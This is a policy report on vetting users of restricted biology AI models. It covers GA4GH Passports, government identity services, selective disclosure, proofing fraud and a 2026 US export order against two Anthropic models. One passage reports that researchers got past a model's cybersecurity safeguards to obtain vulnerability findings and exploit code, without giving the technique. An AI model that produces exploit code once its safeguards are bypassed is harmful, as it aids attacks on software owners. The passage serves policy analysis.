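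Institutions may also confirm researcher status with very little thought. In ELIXIR's pilot, the user logged in through her university, which confirmed that she was a researcher. ELIXIR regarded "faculty" as the affiliation that best matched "researcher". A visa issued this way adds little to a campus login, whereas one from a signing official means that someone with formal authority has vouched for her. The developer can tell the two kinds of visa apart by the "by" field, if the issuer fills it in.

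*Registered access* reports that deciding which institutions to trust was often harder and more controversial than checking individuals. Hospitals, private clinics and charities all employ people with a good reason to see genetic data, and no single register covers them. Personal vouching has problems too, because the person who vouches may be liable for someone whose institution has made no commitment. The paper proposes letting registered users see who has vouched for whom. It cites Debian, a community that maintains a free operating system, where members confirm one another's identity in person with government photo identification.

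ELIXIR's *Bona fide researcher service* also requires users to promise not to identify the people in a dataset, to keep the data confidential and secure, to delete copies they no longer need, and to use the data only for permitted purposes. The designers considered publishing a short summary of each user's research plans but did not require one.

These rules make sense for low-risk genetic data, where the main danger is a breach of privacy. They don't cover the most serious danger of a biology model, because a researcher could keep every promise about participants' data and still use the model to design a more transmissible virus.

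### Passports in use

#### NIH

NIH's common login, RAS, has been a Passport broker since 2020. Its visas carry decisions from dbGaP, NIH's database of genetic and health studies. Each authorisation contains much more detail than the standard grant. Internet2's *CIO Perspectives On Federated Cybersecurity* (2023) lists its contents: the study and its version, the group of participants, the type of consent they gave, the user's role, an expiry date and the authority that approved it.

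Platforms are still adopting the system. In February, BioData Catalyst's *Release Note* (2026) announced a feature that lets users retrieve the list of studies in their RAS Passport. On 25 March 2026, Terra began using the Passport to decide which controlled datasets in AnVIL, a large genomic collection, each user may open. NIH's technical guide doesn't give the number of people who hold NIH visas.

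NIH forbids other brokers from repackaging its visas, requires partner platforms to sign a security agreement, and reserves the right to test and inspect their clearinghouses. Joining RAS takes about 8 to 10 weeks. An AI company could presumably meet these requirements, but NIH built RAS for systems that give access to NIH data, which a commercial biology model does not provide.

#### ELIXIR and Life Science Login

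ELIXIR's login service began in late 2016 and had 1,000 users a year later. Life Science Login, which several European research infrastructures share, replaced it in 2022. *ELIXIR Science and Data Platforms for UK National Federated Compute Services* (Maccallum, 2026) reports more than 13,000 active users and 300 connected services in 2025. *Infrastructures in LS Login & LS Login usage*, an undated presentation by Bucik, reports about 18,000 users and 230 services. The higher user count may include inactive accounts.

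Most of these people probably use it only to log in. In 2021, just 32 ELIXIR services, some of them test systems, read permissions from Passports. The login itself is weak evidence of affiliation. AIDA Data Hub's *Life Science federation login* lists ORCID, GitHub, LinkedIn, Google and Apple as options for users whose institution is missing. A developer that accepted Life Science Login would also have to check the affiliation visa, or it might admit anyone with a Google account.

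Stronger checks may come from the Genomic Data Infrastructure, a project to build a network for access to genetic data across Europe. Bucik lists strongly vetted identities, Passport support and logins for people outside academia among the project's requirements. If it succeeds, European scientists at companies and hospitals may get credentials that universities can't give them.

#### Autism research, Australia and China

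Autism Speaks, a US charity, has used Passports since 2019 to control access to MSSNG, a collection of thousands of genomes from families affected by autism. The charity also belongs to the Autism Sharing Initiative, whose members plan to accept visas from one another's committees. Each member keeps its own policy. It can choose which outside approvals to accept, or offer less sensitive data to people another committee has approved. This is the closest existing precedent for AI companies that want to recognise one another's vetted users while keeping their own rules.

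In 2021, Voisin and colleagues listed projects in Australia, Africa, Canada and Japan as considering the standard. Australian Genomics, a national research network, had earlier considered asking registered users for the number and title of their ethics approval, which anyone could then look up. AI developers could ask for biosafety approval numbers in the same way if institutions published them.

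In August 2026 GA4GH featured a bioinformatics centre in China's Greater Bay Area that uses Passports and other GA4GH standards. NIH bars institutions in China from its controlled repositories, but organisations that don't trust one another can still use the same format because each clearinghouse chooses which issuers to accept. Voisin and colleagues list the lack of a common trust framework as a limitation of the standard, since each group has to agree on its own rules for admitting and assessing issuers.

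### Plans for version 2.0

The Passport specification is at version 1.2.1, and its companion dates from January 2023. GA4GH's *Towards Passport / AAI 2.0* (2026) describes a working session that GA4GH held in April 2026 to agree a roadmap for their successor, so none of the following is yet part of the standard.

One proposal is to send a token made for a particular task instead of a Passport that has grown too large. This would also help privacy, since a model developer doesn't need to see every medical dataset that a user is allowed to open. Another is a Passport that contains only an identity and no permissions. The session also considered Verifiable Credentials, a general standard for signed digital statements, and possibly Passports for AI agents. An agent that runs analyses for Ana Ruiz might then present its own credentials, so a clearinghouse could distinguish its requests from hers.

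### A visa for a biology model

A developer could try to use existing visas as evidence that someone is a serious scientist. A grant of access to a dataset is some evidence, because a committee has looked at the researcher and her project. But according to GA4GH's FAQ, Passports carry no details of the approval process or its conditions. The developer would know that a committee had approved something, but not what the researcher proposed to do or how carefully the committee checked her identity. The committee was also judging whether the project respected the wishes and privacy of the people who gave their data, rather than whether the researcher was a serious scientist.

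Many researchers who should have access would have no visas, because Passports have spread mainly among users of human genetic data. A virologist who works only with virus sequences may never have needed a committee's permission, while a cancer geneticist with no interest in viruses may hold dozens of visas.

The obvious remedy is a new visa meaning "approved for this model tier". The standard allows custom visa types if the organisation introducing one coordinates with GA4GH and includes only the personal data that authorisation requires. Clearinghouses must ignore types they do not support, so a new one would cause no problems elsewhere. GA4GH's public registry of custom visas has one entry, the NIH visa, dated 30 June 2020. NIH needed its own type to fit many detailed authorisations into one visa.

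One entry in more than six years suggests that few organisations have found a custom visa worth the effort. AI developers may not need one, because the standard ControlledAccessGrants type covers "a dataset or other object", which seems to include a restricted model. The visa's value could identify the model tier, its source could be a review committee, and a condition could require a recent affiliation visa from the user's university. It could expire after 12 hours, like NIH's sample. A ResearcherStatus visa could point to a new biosecurity vetting procedure instead of registered access.

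The format is ready, but an organisation is still needed to issue the visa. A developer could issue it to its own users, but would gain little over an entry in its own database. GA4GH says that an organisation with a single broker and issuer may see few benefits beyond an ordinary login. The effort is worthwhile only if several developers accept the same visa.

University biosafety officers are better placed to know about the work, and a signing official could commit the institution to their judgement. But developers would then depend on many offices, each with its own standards and workload. A small college might approve a project that a large research university would examine for weeks.

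A shared review committee looks more practical. Several developers could agree on its rules. The committee could then take signed statements from biosafety officers as evidence, check the applicant's identity and issue one visa for all the developers. Each developer could still refuse a user, as members of the Autism Sharing Initiative can. Voisin and colleagues report that GA4GH planned to study something similar for genetic data, where a committee might review an application more lightly if another committee had already approved it.

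Such a committee would need money, staff who understand dangerous biology, and a quick way to tell every developer when it withdraws an approval. It would also take some of the blame if someone it had approved misused a model. Data access committees have accepted that kind of responsibility for patients' privacy, usually for datasets that their own institutions or funders produced. They have no comparable reason to accept it for an AI company's model, so the developers would probably have to set up and pay for the committee themselves.

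## Government identity services: Login.gov, ID.me, GOV.UK One Login and the European wallet

A shared review committee, or a developer that vets users itself, would have to check each applicant's identity before granting access. Governments already run or pay for services that do this for taxes, benefits and research grants. The US government has Login.gov, and several of its agencies also use ID.me, a private company. Britain has GOV.UK One Login. The European Union is introducing a digital identity wallet, a phone app that stores digital versions of official documents.

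These services confirm a person's identity but don't show whether that person is a scientist. A developer also has to find out whether it is allowed to use them.

| Service | Assurance level | People | Open to a private AI company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login.gov | IAL2, if the agency chooses the version with a face match | Over 100 million accounts; no public count of verified ones | Apparently not |
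| ID.me | IAL2 | 157 million users, 80 million of them verified at IAL2 | Yes, as a paying client |
| GOV.UK One Login | "Medium" on the British scale | Over 23 million users; 15 million proven identities by March 2026 | Apparently not |
| European wallet | "High" on the EU scale, in most countries' plans | No overall count; most countries have yet to launch | Yes, after registration |

### Login.gov

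To verify her identity online with Login.gov, a user photographs her driving licence or another accepted document and enters her Social Security number. Login.gov compares her details with government and commercial records. For IAL2, the middle of NIST's identity assurance levels, she also takes a selfie, which software compares with the document's photo. The US Postal Service also checks documents in person at post offices, according to Login.gov's *Fact sheet*.

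The newest kind of identity evidence is a driving licence stored on a phone. *Mobile driver's licenses now widely accepted at Login-dot-gov for ID verification* (Will, 2026) reports that Login.gov now accepts licences held in Google and Samsung wallets. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs Login.gov, introduced this partly to counter AI-generated deepfakes, since the issuer's signature on a digital licence is hard to forge.

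With the user's consent, Login.gov gives the agency she is dealing with verified facts such as her name, phone number and Social Security number. Login.gov now lets each person keep only one account verified at IAL2, according to *Next ConMon Meeting*, a notice to partner agencies. This rule would be particularly useful to an AI developer, because someone banned from a service could not simply verify a second account the way she could open a second ORCID record.

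Login.gov does not appear to be open to AI companies. The Office of Management and Budget's *Scaling Use of Login.gov to Deliver a Universal Sign-on for Public Services* (2026) orders federal agencies to offer it on their public websites and describes it as "purpose-built for public sector needs". The order has no provision for private companies to accept Login.gov logins. Login.gov's *Program Roadmap* (2025) reports that it serves 54 agencies and states and does not mention businesses. NIH can send a researcher to Login.gov when her university's login does not meet its requirements, but an AI developer will probably have to send her to a commercial service.

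### ID.me

ID.me sells identity verification to companies as well as government agencies. Its *Verifying Your Identity with Self Service* (2025) says the online route takes 5 to 10 minutes. The user needs a smartphone, a Social Security number and a US driving licence, state identity card, passport or passport card, and must upload the document and record a video selfie. Biometric Update's *ID.me reaches 130M digital wallet users, 60M verified to IAL2* reports that people can also reach Identity Assurance Level 2 (IAL2) by video chat or in person.

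The number of people with a verified account has grown quickly. ID.me (2024) announced in January of that year that it had verified 50 million people at IAL2. Sacra's *Government funded acquisition of verified wallets*, a profile from an investor research firm, gives the company's figure for December 2025 as 80 million. This count is much more useful to a relying party than the total of 157 million users, about half of whom have not reached IAL2.

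A user can reuse her verified identity with other clients. A biologist who verified her identity with ID.me to reach an NIH repository or see her tax records could log in to a restricted model with the same account. The developer would not need to collect a copy of her passport, and she would not need to record another selfie unless the developer asked for a new check.

ID.me also sells verification of single attributes, such as age, military status or student status. Sacra reports that more than 600 brands pay for this, presumably mostly to offer discounts to eligible customers. Student status is the closest of these to what a developer of biology models wants to check, but it includes first-year history students and excludes postdocs.

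ID.me's appeal to developers depends partly on government policy. The Office of Management and Budget now lets agencies keep identity services other than Login.gov only for needs that Login.gov can't fully meet, or to spare large groups of existing users from switching. Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren objected in October to the continued use of ID.me by the Treasury and the IRS, according to FedScoop's *Treasury, IRS use of third-party ID verification under fire* (2026). If agencies drop ID.me, fewer scientists will already have an account, and more will have to verify themselves just to use a model.

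### GOV.UK One Login

One Login has the most generous list of documents of the three existing services. The guidance page *How users can prove their identity* describes three routes:

1. In the app, the user scans a British photocard driving licence, a British residence document or any passport with a biometric chip. The app checks that the document is real, that a live person is holding the phone and that her face matches the photo.
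2. At a post office, staff scan her photo ID after she has entered its details online. This route also accepts EU driving licences and national identity cards from the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein.
3. Online, she answers questions based on her credit record, for example about her phone contract. She must also have a British passport or driving licence.

A Spanish virologist at a London university could therefore use her Spanish passport in the app.

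The government has been adding more sources of identity evidence for people with little credit history. In February it introduced questions drawn from benefits records, according to the Government Digital Service's *How GDS and DWP worked together to improve GOV.UK One Login* (2026). *UK adds open banking to GOV.UK One Login identity verification* (McConvey, 2026) reports a £4.7 million contract that will let people share information their bank has already verified.

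A government service that uses One Login always receives the user's name and date of birth, the level of confidence in their identity, an identifier and an email address. The service can also request three years of postal addresses and passport or licence details, though it may have to give a reason. If an identity shows signs of fraud, One Login can pass on more information. This warning would be valuable to an AI developer because a university login includes nothing similar.

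The level of confidence is "medium". *Checking users' identities*, written for government teams, says this lowers the risk from invented identities and from impostors who have found someone's details on social media or who know some private information, as a member of the victim's personnel department might. But *Managing digital identity* (2026), by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, notes that some services, including criminal record checks, need a higher level. A developer might reasonably want that higher level for someone asking how viruses evade immunity, since an employer gets it for a new teacher.

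A minister told Parliament in March that people had proved over 15 million identities through One Login (Parallel Parliament, *Electronic Government*, 2026). Telecompaper's *iProov wins GBP 45 mln ID verification contract for One Login service* now puts the number of users at over 23 million, but some of them may have signed in without proving their identity.

Like Login.gov, One Login seems to be closed to AI companies. *About GOV.UK One Login* says it is available to central government departments and agencies, and invites other organisations to get in touch. But the sign-up instructions in *Get started with GOV.UK One Login* address only central government services, and even a test account requires a government email address.

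A developer in Britain could use a private provider instead. The National Audit Office counted 47 providers with 64 certified services on the official register at the end of June. These providers may also give developers indirect access to government documents. Biometric Update's *UK touts improvements to GOV.UK, prepares to roll out mDL in 2026* describes plans for the providers to test sharing data from the new digital driving licence with third parties.

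Private providers may also outlast government schemes. Britain cancelled a national identity card after issuing fewer than 15,000, and in 2023 it closed One Login's predecessor, GOV.UK Verify, which had almost 10 million accounts. This July it dropped a plan for a new government-issued digital identity. A developer that had built its access check around any of these would have had to rebuild it.

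### The European wallet and its deadline

The European Digital Identity Wallet is the only one of the three government schemes that private companies can plan to use directly. EU law requires every member state to offer at least one wallet to citizens, residents and businesses, but people do not have to use it. According to Manaila and Tullis, a state can build the wallet itself, commission a private firm to build it, or recognise one that a firm has developed independently.

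EU countries must offer a digital identity wallet by 24 December 2026, and most will miss the deadline. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in mid-September that three of the 27 member states had delivered one. An industry tracker, *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption*, still counted three wallets in production on 26 October, with eight countries in public pilots and 22 in closed ones. The tracker covers 37 countries, ten of them outside the EU.

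| Country | Position in autumn 2026, according to the tracker |
|---|---|
| Denmark | "Live / pending"; the AltID app verifies age and identity but lacks some of the wallet's functions |
| Italy | "Live / pending"; combines the public IO app with accredited private wallets |
| Poland | Nearly 10 million people use version 2.0 of the mObywatel app; the government promises to add the wallet's functions by the end of the year |
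| Germany | Launch of d-you planned for 2 January 2027 |
| Sweden | First version due on a test platform in December 2026 |
| Norway | Public test version; deadline a year later, because it is outside the EU |

Even three may be too many. In Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026), Latvian official Gatis Ozols said that practically no country would meet the deadline and that he expected the wallet in the first half of 2027. The European Commission is still working on the certification requirements, so a country can have an app that people use every day but no certified wallet. This probably explains why the counts disagree with Ozols's statement.

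Developers can begin technical work before the launches. Since January, Germany has run a test environment for companies that want to rely on the wallet and organisations that want to issue documents into it. France, Norway and Poland have opened similar ones.

#### What a developer has to do to accept it

Under the EU's revised regulation on electronic identity, known as eIDAS, a company that wants to rely on wallets must register in the member state where it is established and declare which data it will request and how it will use them. It may not ask users for any other data. An American developer would presumably register through a European subsidiary. Before registering, it should decide whether it needs dates of birth to distinguish users from people with the same name on a sanctions list.

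Some regulated companies will have to accept the wallet. According to Namirial, an Italian company that sells digital identity products, they have until a year after the launch deadline to do so. RIA, Estonia's information system authority, explains in *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)* that the duty covers services that need electronic identification and belong to categories listed in the regulation. A developer outside those categories can still accept the wallet voluntarily.

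The regulation complicates access checks because it bars a company from refusing a pseudonym unless EU or national law requires the company to identify the user. No binding law yet requires developers to verify who uses their models, so a European user might argue that a developer cannot insist on her legal name. The developer could reply that nobody has to use the restricted model, but it would need legal advice before relying on that argument.

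### Selective disclosure

A person who shows her passport to prove her name also reveals her date of birth, nationality and passport number. Selective disclosure means showing one fact and withholding the rest. The National Audit Office gives the example of someone who proves she is over 18 without revealing her date of birth.

The wallet's document formats make this possible roughly as follows:

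1. The issuer, such as a national identity authority, lists the facts about the virologist separately. It adds a long random number to each one and runs the result through a formula that produces a short fingerprint, called a hash.
2. The issuer signs the list of fingerprints. The virologist's wallet stores the signed list, the facts and the random numbers.
3. The developer requests her name. Her phone shows who is asking and for what, and she agrees.
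4. The wallet sends the signed list, her name and the random number that belongs to it. It also signs the reply with a key stored on her phone, so that a thief who copied the document could not use it elsewhere.
5. The developer's server computes the fingerprint of her name and looks for it in the list. If it is there and both signatures are valid, the issuer must have vouched for that name.

The developer can learn nothing from the other fingerprints. If they were made without the random numbers, it could try every possible date of birth until one matched, but the random numbers create far too many combinations to try.

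With this method, a scientist who fears political attention to her research interests could reveal much less about herself. To use a medium-risk model, she might show only that she holds a relevant doctorate. But the developer could then trace her after an incident only if the issuer or another party agreed to identify her on request, and an authority that issued a diploma years ago may be unable to tell which holder has just shown it.

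### Diplomas and professional status

Unlike Login.gov and One Login, the European wallet could eventually carry evidence that its owner is a scientist. People will be able to store education records in it, as well as identity cards and driving licences, according to Daily Baltic. The National Audit Office names universities and employers as possible issuers of such digital documents.

| Document in the wallet | What it would add to a verified identity | What it would leave open |
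|---|---|---|
| Doctoral diploma in virology | Her field and level of training | Whether she still does research, and where |
| Licence to practise medicine | A current profession and a regulator who can withdraw it | Whether she does any research |
| Employer's statement of her post | Where she works and in what role | Whether the project is approved |

A diploma would be better evidence of a researcher's field than anything in a university login, and it is harder to obtain by fraud than an ORCID entry. But a diploma never expires, so a virologist who left science in 2015 would still have a valid one. Someone planning an attack may also have one, since real training makes such a person dangerous.

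An employer's statement would be more useful for checking that she still has a post, if it expired quickly or the employer could withdraw it. Universities would have to issue these statements and keep them up to date, and their record with ORCID is discouraging. A wallet might give them more reason to take part if students wanted digital diplomas for job applications, but universities would then probably issue diplomas years before they issued statements about postdocs.

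Scientists who trained outside the EU are harder to cover. A virologist with a doctorate from São Paulo and a job in Munich could get a German wallet as a resident, but her Brazilian university would not have to issue any credentials to it. Older European graduates may also have their degrees only on paper.

### Connecting a verified person to her papers

A developer that verifies someone's identity still has to find the right scientific record for that person. The National Audit Office describes the same problem inside government. It distinguishes verification, which confirms that someone is John Smith, from matching, which finds the right John Smith in a department's files. Departments may list the same man as J. Smith, Smith J. and John H. Smith, and verification doesn't fix those inconsistencies.

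Scientific records are harder to match. One Login would supply a name and date of birth, but ORCID records and papers don't give dates of birth. The developer would also have to ask the applicant to sign in to ORCID.

### Errors and fraud in remote proofing

A developer of a biology model would want to know how often impostors pass each service's checks and how often honest people fail them. None of the four services seems to publish either rate, or how it varies with skin colour, age or sex. Certification means only that an assessor has compared the service with a set of requirements, and a service can meet every requirement and still reject one group of people more often than another.

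British private providers have the same weakness. *UK digital ID providers improve accessibility, but biometric alternatives lag* (McConvey, 2026) describes a report by the Office for Digital Identities and Attributes, which oversees these providers. The report found that accessibility had improved, but that gaps remained in demographic testing and in alternatives for people who can't use a face check. A developer that hires a provider should ask for error rates by group, and have a human review every rejection if the provider can't supply them.

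An assurance label can also be wrong. BTW Media's *Login.gov identity assurance claims accountability* examines a period when partner agencies believed Login.gov's service was IAL2, although its checks were different. Login.gov later added the face match, and Kantara, an independent certification body, certified that version, according to Biometric Update's *Login.gov certified for IAL2 by Kantara with selfie biometrics addition*. Biometric Update's *Login.gov stumbles in federal effort to modernize digital identity* reports that the delay cost the government millions because agencies such as the tax service paid commercial providers in the meantime. Login.gov now describes its basic verification separately from IAL2. GSA says it does not search submitted photos against a database of faces or use them for other purposes.

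The most detailed criticism concerns the security of One Login's systems. Computer Weekly's *Gov.uk One Login yet to meet government cyber security standards* found that, three years after launch, One Login met 21 of the 39 outcomes in the national framework for assessing cyber security. In December 2025, Think Digital Partners' *Whistleblowers warn of extreme security risks in UK government's digital ID system* reported whistleblowers' claims that the system had more than half a million unresolved vulnerabilities, that people without the proper clearance had reached critical parts of it, and that testers had entered sensitive areas without setting off an alert.

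A month later, the Government Digital Service, which runs One Login, published *Our approach to keeping GOV.UK One Login secure* (2026). It gives a general assurance that One Login follows strict security standards, similar to those in the private sector, but no new count of vulnerabilities or of outcomes met. The half million may include many trivial faults, so the number alone is a poor measure of the danger. The silent alarms are more worrying because an attacker who could alter records inside an identity service might create a verified person without facing a camera. Every relying party would then receive a correctly signed statement about that person.

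Organisations filed over 240,000 cases of identity fraud to Britain's National Fraud Database in 2025, according to Enabling Digital Identity's *Understanding cyber security across the digital identity ecosystem* (2026), a government blog post. That figure covers the whole economy, so it shows how common attempts are but not how often remote proofing fails. The National Audit Office points out that Social Security numbers in the United States are held in many insecure databases and are a frequent target for theft. Login.gov and ID.me both ask for one, but it is weak evidence of identity by itself, so proofing has to rely mainly on the document and face checks.

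### Scientists without a usable service

Most public debate about these services concerns people who lack documents, such as benefit claimants with no passport. One Login has no completely offline route, its app needs a fairly recent phone, and according to its guidance it "does not work for everyone yet". Working scientists are less likely to have these problems, because many travel to conferences and own a passport and a smartphone.

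Scientists are more likely to need an identity service from a country that has few records of them. The Office of Management and Budget acknowledges that people living abroad may have few official US records, which makes them harder to verify. Login.gov's roadmap includes support for international users, but ID.me's self-service route still requires a US document and a Social Security number. A newly arrived postdoc in Boston may have neither and would then need the video or in-person route. The foreign researchers whom NIH sends to ID.me would presumably need it too.

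Outside the United States and Europe, each national identity service has its own contract, technical format and price. Singapore's state service, Singpass, already works with private companies. Australia planned to admit accredited private providers to its system from 1 December 2026 and to charge businesses that rely on it from January, according to IDM's *UK Retreats on Digital ID Card*. A developer with only twelve biologists using its model in Singapore may not think a connection to Singpass is worth building.

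A virologist in Kano has no account with any of the four services, and her university probably doesn't offer a federation login. If she has a passport with a chip, a commercial provider could verify her at IAL2. A colleague without a passport would have to find a provider that accepts another Nigerian document, or persuade the developer to verify her by video call.

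## The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest Claude models. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it shut both models down for everyone. The government was worried about hacking, not biology, but it could try to impose the same rule on a model for virologists. The developer would then need evidence of users' nationality, which most credentials that scientists already hold do not contain.

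### From the letter to the models' return

Anthropic had released the models three days earlier. Claude Fable 5 was open to the public and had safeguards against dangerous cybersecurity work. Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, available only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems.

The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time and covered the company's own foreign employees. The law firm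 HSF Kramer reports in *License to model* (2026) that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

Officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get hold of the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's side as told by David Sacks, a former White House adviser, who said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that Anthropic refused.

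Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including a competitor's, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit code. The company argued that if a bypass this narrow justified a recall, no company could release a new model. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a clear process set out in law. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the order before Congress in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order reflected the government's own evaluation of the risks and had not needed review by other departments.

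Access returned in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic reopen Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, although it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The company promised officials earlier access to future models and prompt warning of serious bypasses. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks its commitments or circumstances change, according to Cybersecurity News (2026).

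The letter of 26 June made access depend on a user's employer instead of her nationality. A Canadian engineer could use Mythos 5 if she worked for a listed organisation, and the organisation already knew whether she did. Unlike Login.gov, a university login can provide evidence of where someone works.

### Who counts as a foreign national

Under US export law, every individual is a "foreign person" except US citizens, lawful permanent residents (green card holders) and protected persons such as refugees and people granted asylum. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Export FAQs* sets out these exceptions. Having an American employer or living in the US for ten years on temporary visas does not change this status.

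| Scientist | Foreign person? |
|---|---|
| Spanish postdoc in Boston on a work visa | Yes |
| Chinese citizen with a green card in the same laboratory | No |
| Syrian virologist granted asylum in the United States | No |
| Canadian in Toronto who works for a US company | Yes |
| US citizen at a university in Munich | No, but Lutnick's letter also required a licence for exports to any foreign destination |

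Unlike a place of birth, this status can change from one day to the next. If the Spanish postdoc receives a green card in May, a check that relies on her April record will wrongly exclude her.

Export rules normally depend on the foreign person's country too. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. The company needs a licence only if it would need one to send the technology there. BIS goes by the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so it treats an Indian citizen who has settled permanently in Britain as British. Lutnick's order instead required a licence for every foreign person, whatever the country or purpose. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes such a requirement as unprecedented.

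Other US rules define the groups differently. The rules for arms exports count every citizenship a person has ever held, as Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains. The Justice Department's rule on data transfers, which NIH cited when it barred institutions in countries of concern, treats anyone in the United States as a US person. This includes citizens of those countries, according to the text in CustomsMobile's *United States person or U.S. person*. A Chinese postdoc on a visa in Boston is therefore a US person under the Justice Department's rule and a foreign person under Commerce's. A credential that labelled her as either would have to name the rule it followed.

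### Which credentials carry citizenship

| Credential | Citizenship included? | Nearest available fact |
|---|---|---|
| University login | Not in any of the standard REFEDS sets | Home organisation |
| ORCID | No | Employers, often entered by the researcher |
| GA4GH Passport | Not in any of the five standard visa types | Role at an institution |
| Login.gov | Not among the facts it normally passes on | Social Security number |
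| European wallet | Yes, nationality is a required field in the core identity data | None needed for nationality, but nothing on US residence status |

American universities often know the immigration status of their foreign staff. Research employers must consider deemed exports when they apply for certain work visas, and New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export* describes the certification on the visa form. But this information, like the passport checks in personnel files, probably doesn't reach the login system. With some work, a university could send it to a developer as an extra attribute or put it in a custom GA4GH visa.

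A Social Security number doesn't prove that someone is a US citizen, because foreigners with permission to work can get one. The document used to verify a Login.gov or ID.me account may not prove it either. Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5* points out that a driving licence doesn't show citizenship in most states.

The European wallet comes closest, but it would have been of little use in June. It could show that Ana Ruiz is Spanish, but not that she has a green card, and most Americans will never have a European wallet. A developer could use it to recognise many people it had to exclude, but hardly anyone it could admit. The wallet would work better for a rule against citizens of particular countries, though it could miss a person with two nationalities if it listed only one.

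A US passport is the most convenient evidence for an order like Lutnick's, and a commercial proofing company can check it. Many citizens don't have a passport, and permanent residents and refugees would need to show other documents.

### IP addresses and billing countries

Developers already see where a user's internet connection appears to be and which country the payment comes from, but neither would have let Anthropic comply with the order, because neither shows nationality. If a foreign researcher works in Boston on a visa, her connection has an American address and her university pays from an American account, so these checks can't distinguish her from a colleague who is a US citizen. That colleague will look foreign if he logs in from a conference in Lisbon, and anyone can appear to be in another country by using a virtual private network (VPN).

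Access through an API makes both signals less reliable. The developer sees the address of the server that sent the request, which may be in a Virginia data centre regardless of who typed the question. One account may also serve a whole company. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that foreign employees may reach a restricted model through internal tools or automated agents without logging in to it themselves.

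A developer could enforce part of Lutnick's order by using internet addresses to block most ordinary traffic from a particular country, but this would not block any of the foreign nationals inside the United States.

### What lawyers advised, and what developers have done

Law firms told companies to prepare for another order. Greenberg Traurig's advice is the most concrete, and much of it is for businesses that have built AI models into their own software:

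- consider whether they need controls to assess the nationality of users;
- find every tool that can call a restricted model, including through fallback settings or an alias for the latest version;
- work out which foreign employees, contractors and affiliates can reach the model directly or indirectly;
- prepare to disable or reroute those connections, and keep records of when they did so.

HSF Kramer adds reviews of supplier contracts and contingency plans for losing a model at short notice. Much of this work falls to the customer because an employer can find out its staff's immigration status far more easily than an AI developer can. The developer would then have to rely on the customer's word, as it relies on a university's word about affiliation.

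Whether developers need nationality checks depends partly on whether remote access to a model counts as an export, which is legally unsettled. BIS published three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and Mayer Brown notes that they were still on the BIS website after the order. The essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* in the Harvard Law Review argues that someone who sends a question to a model never sees its weights or code, so the company has not released the technology to that person. But a foreign laboratory can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, and the essay predicts that Commerce will argue that access therefore amounts to release. Rozenshtein suggests the government could also argue that some answers might themselves count as controlled technology.

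Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued over the order on 23 June, a week before Lutnick withdrew it. Developers can't safely assume the government won't try again. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his office has tools to limit the spread of models.

No major developer seems to have announced a nationality check since. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the shutdown to say that it may collect citizenship and nationality, presumably because of the order, but the policy's published text doesn't support this. A comparison by ConductAtlas shows that Anthropic published the revised policy on 8 June, four days before the letter arrived. The new passage on verification covers images of government identity documents and mentions ID numbers and dates of birth, but not nationality. An Anthropic engineer also said the change had nothing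 to do with the two models, according to Gizmodo.

Anthropic describes the check as a way to confirm age or identity, though it is easy to mistake for a nationality check because an image of a passport shows nationality. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026) limits the change to consumer accounts, so it does not cover a laboratory that uses the API. The check would also be awkward to combine with academic credentials or the newer government ones, because Anthropic's *Identity verification* rules out student cards, employee badges and driving licences stored on a phone.

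### Whether academic credentials should carry nationality

The best argument for adding nationality is that if Anthropic had already known each user's status, it might have been able to keep Fable 5 running for citizens and permanent residents in the United States instead of shutting out everyone. No company can check the documents of hundreds of millions of people in 90 minutes, so it would have to collect this information before an order arrives.

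Supporters can also point out that export law has long treated nationality as relevant in laboratories. BIS's guidance says there is no more effective way to disclose sensitive technical information than working side by side. According to Mondaq, the inspector general responsible for BIS recommended a stricter rule based on country of birth, because someone from a sensitive country could otherwise avoid scrutiny by becoming a citizen or permanent resident elsewhere. BIS rejected the recommendation.

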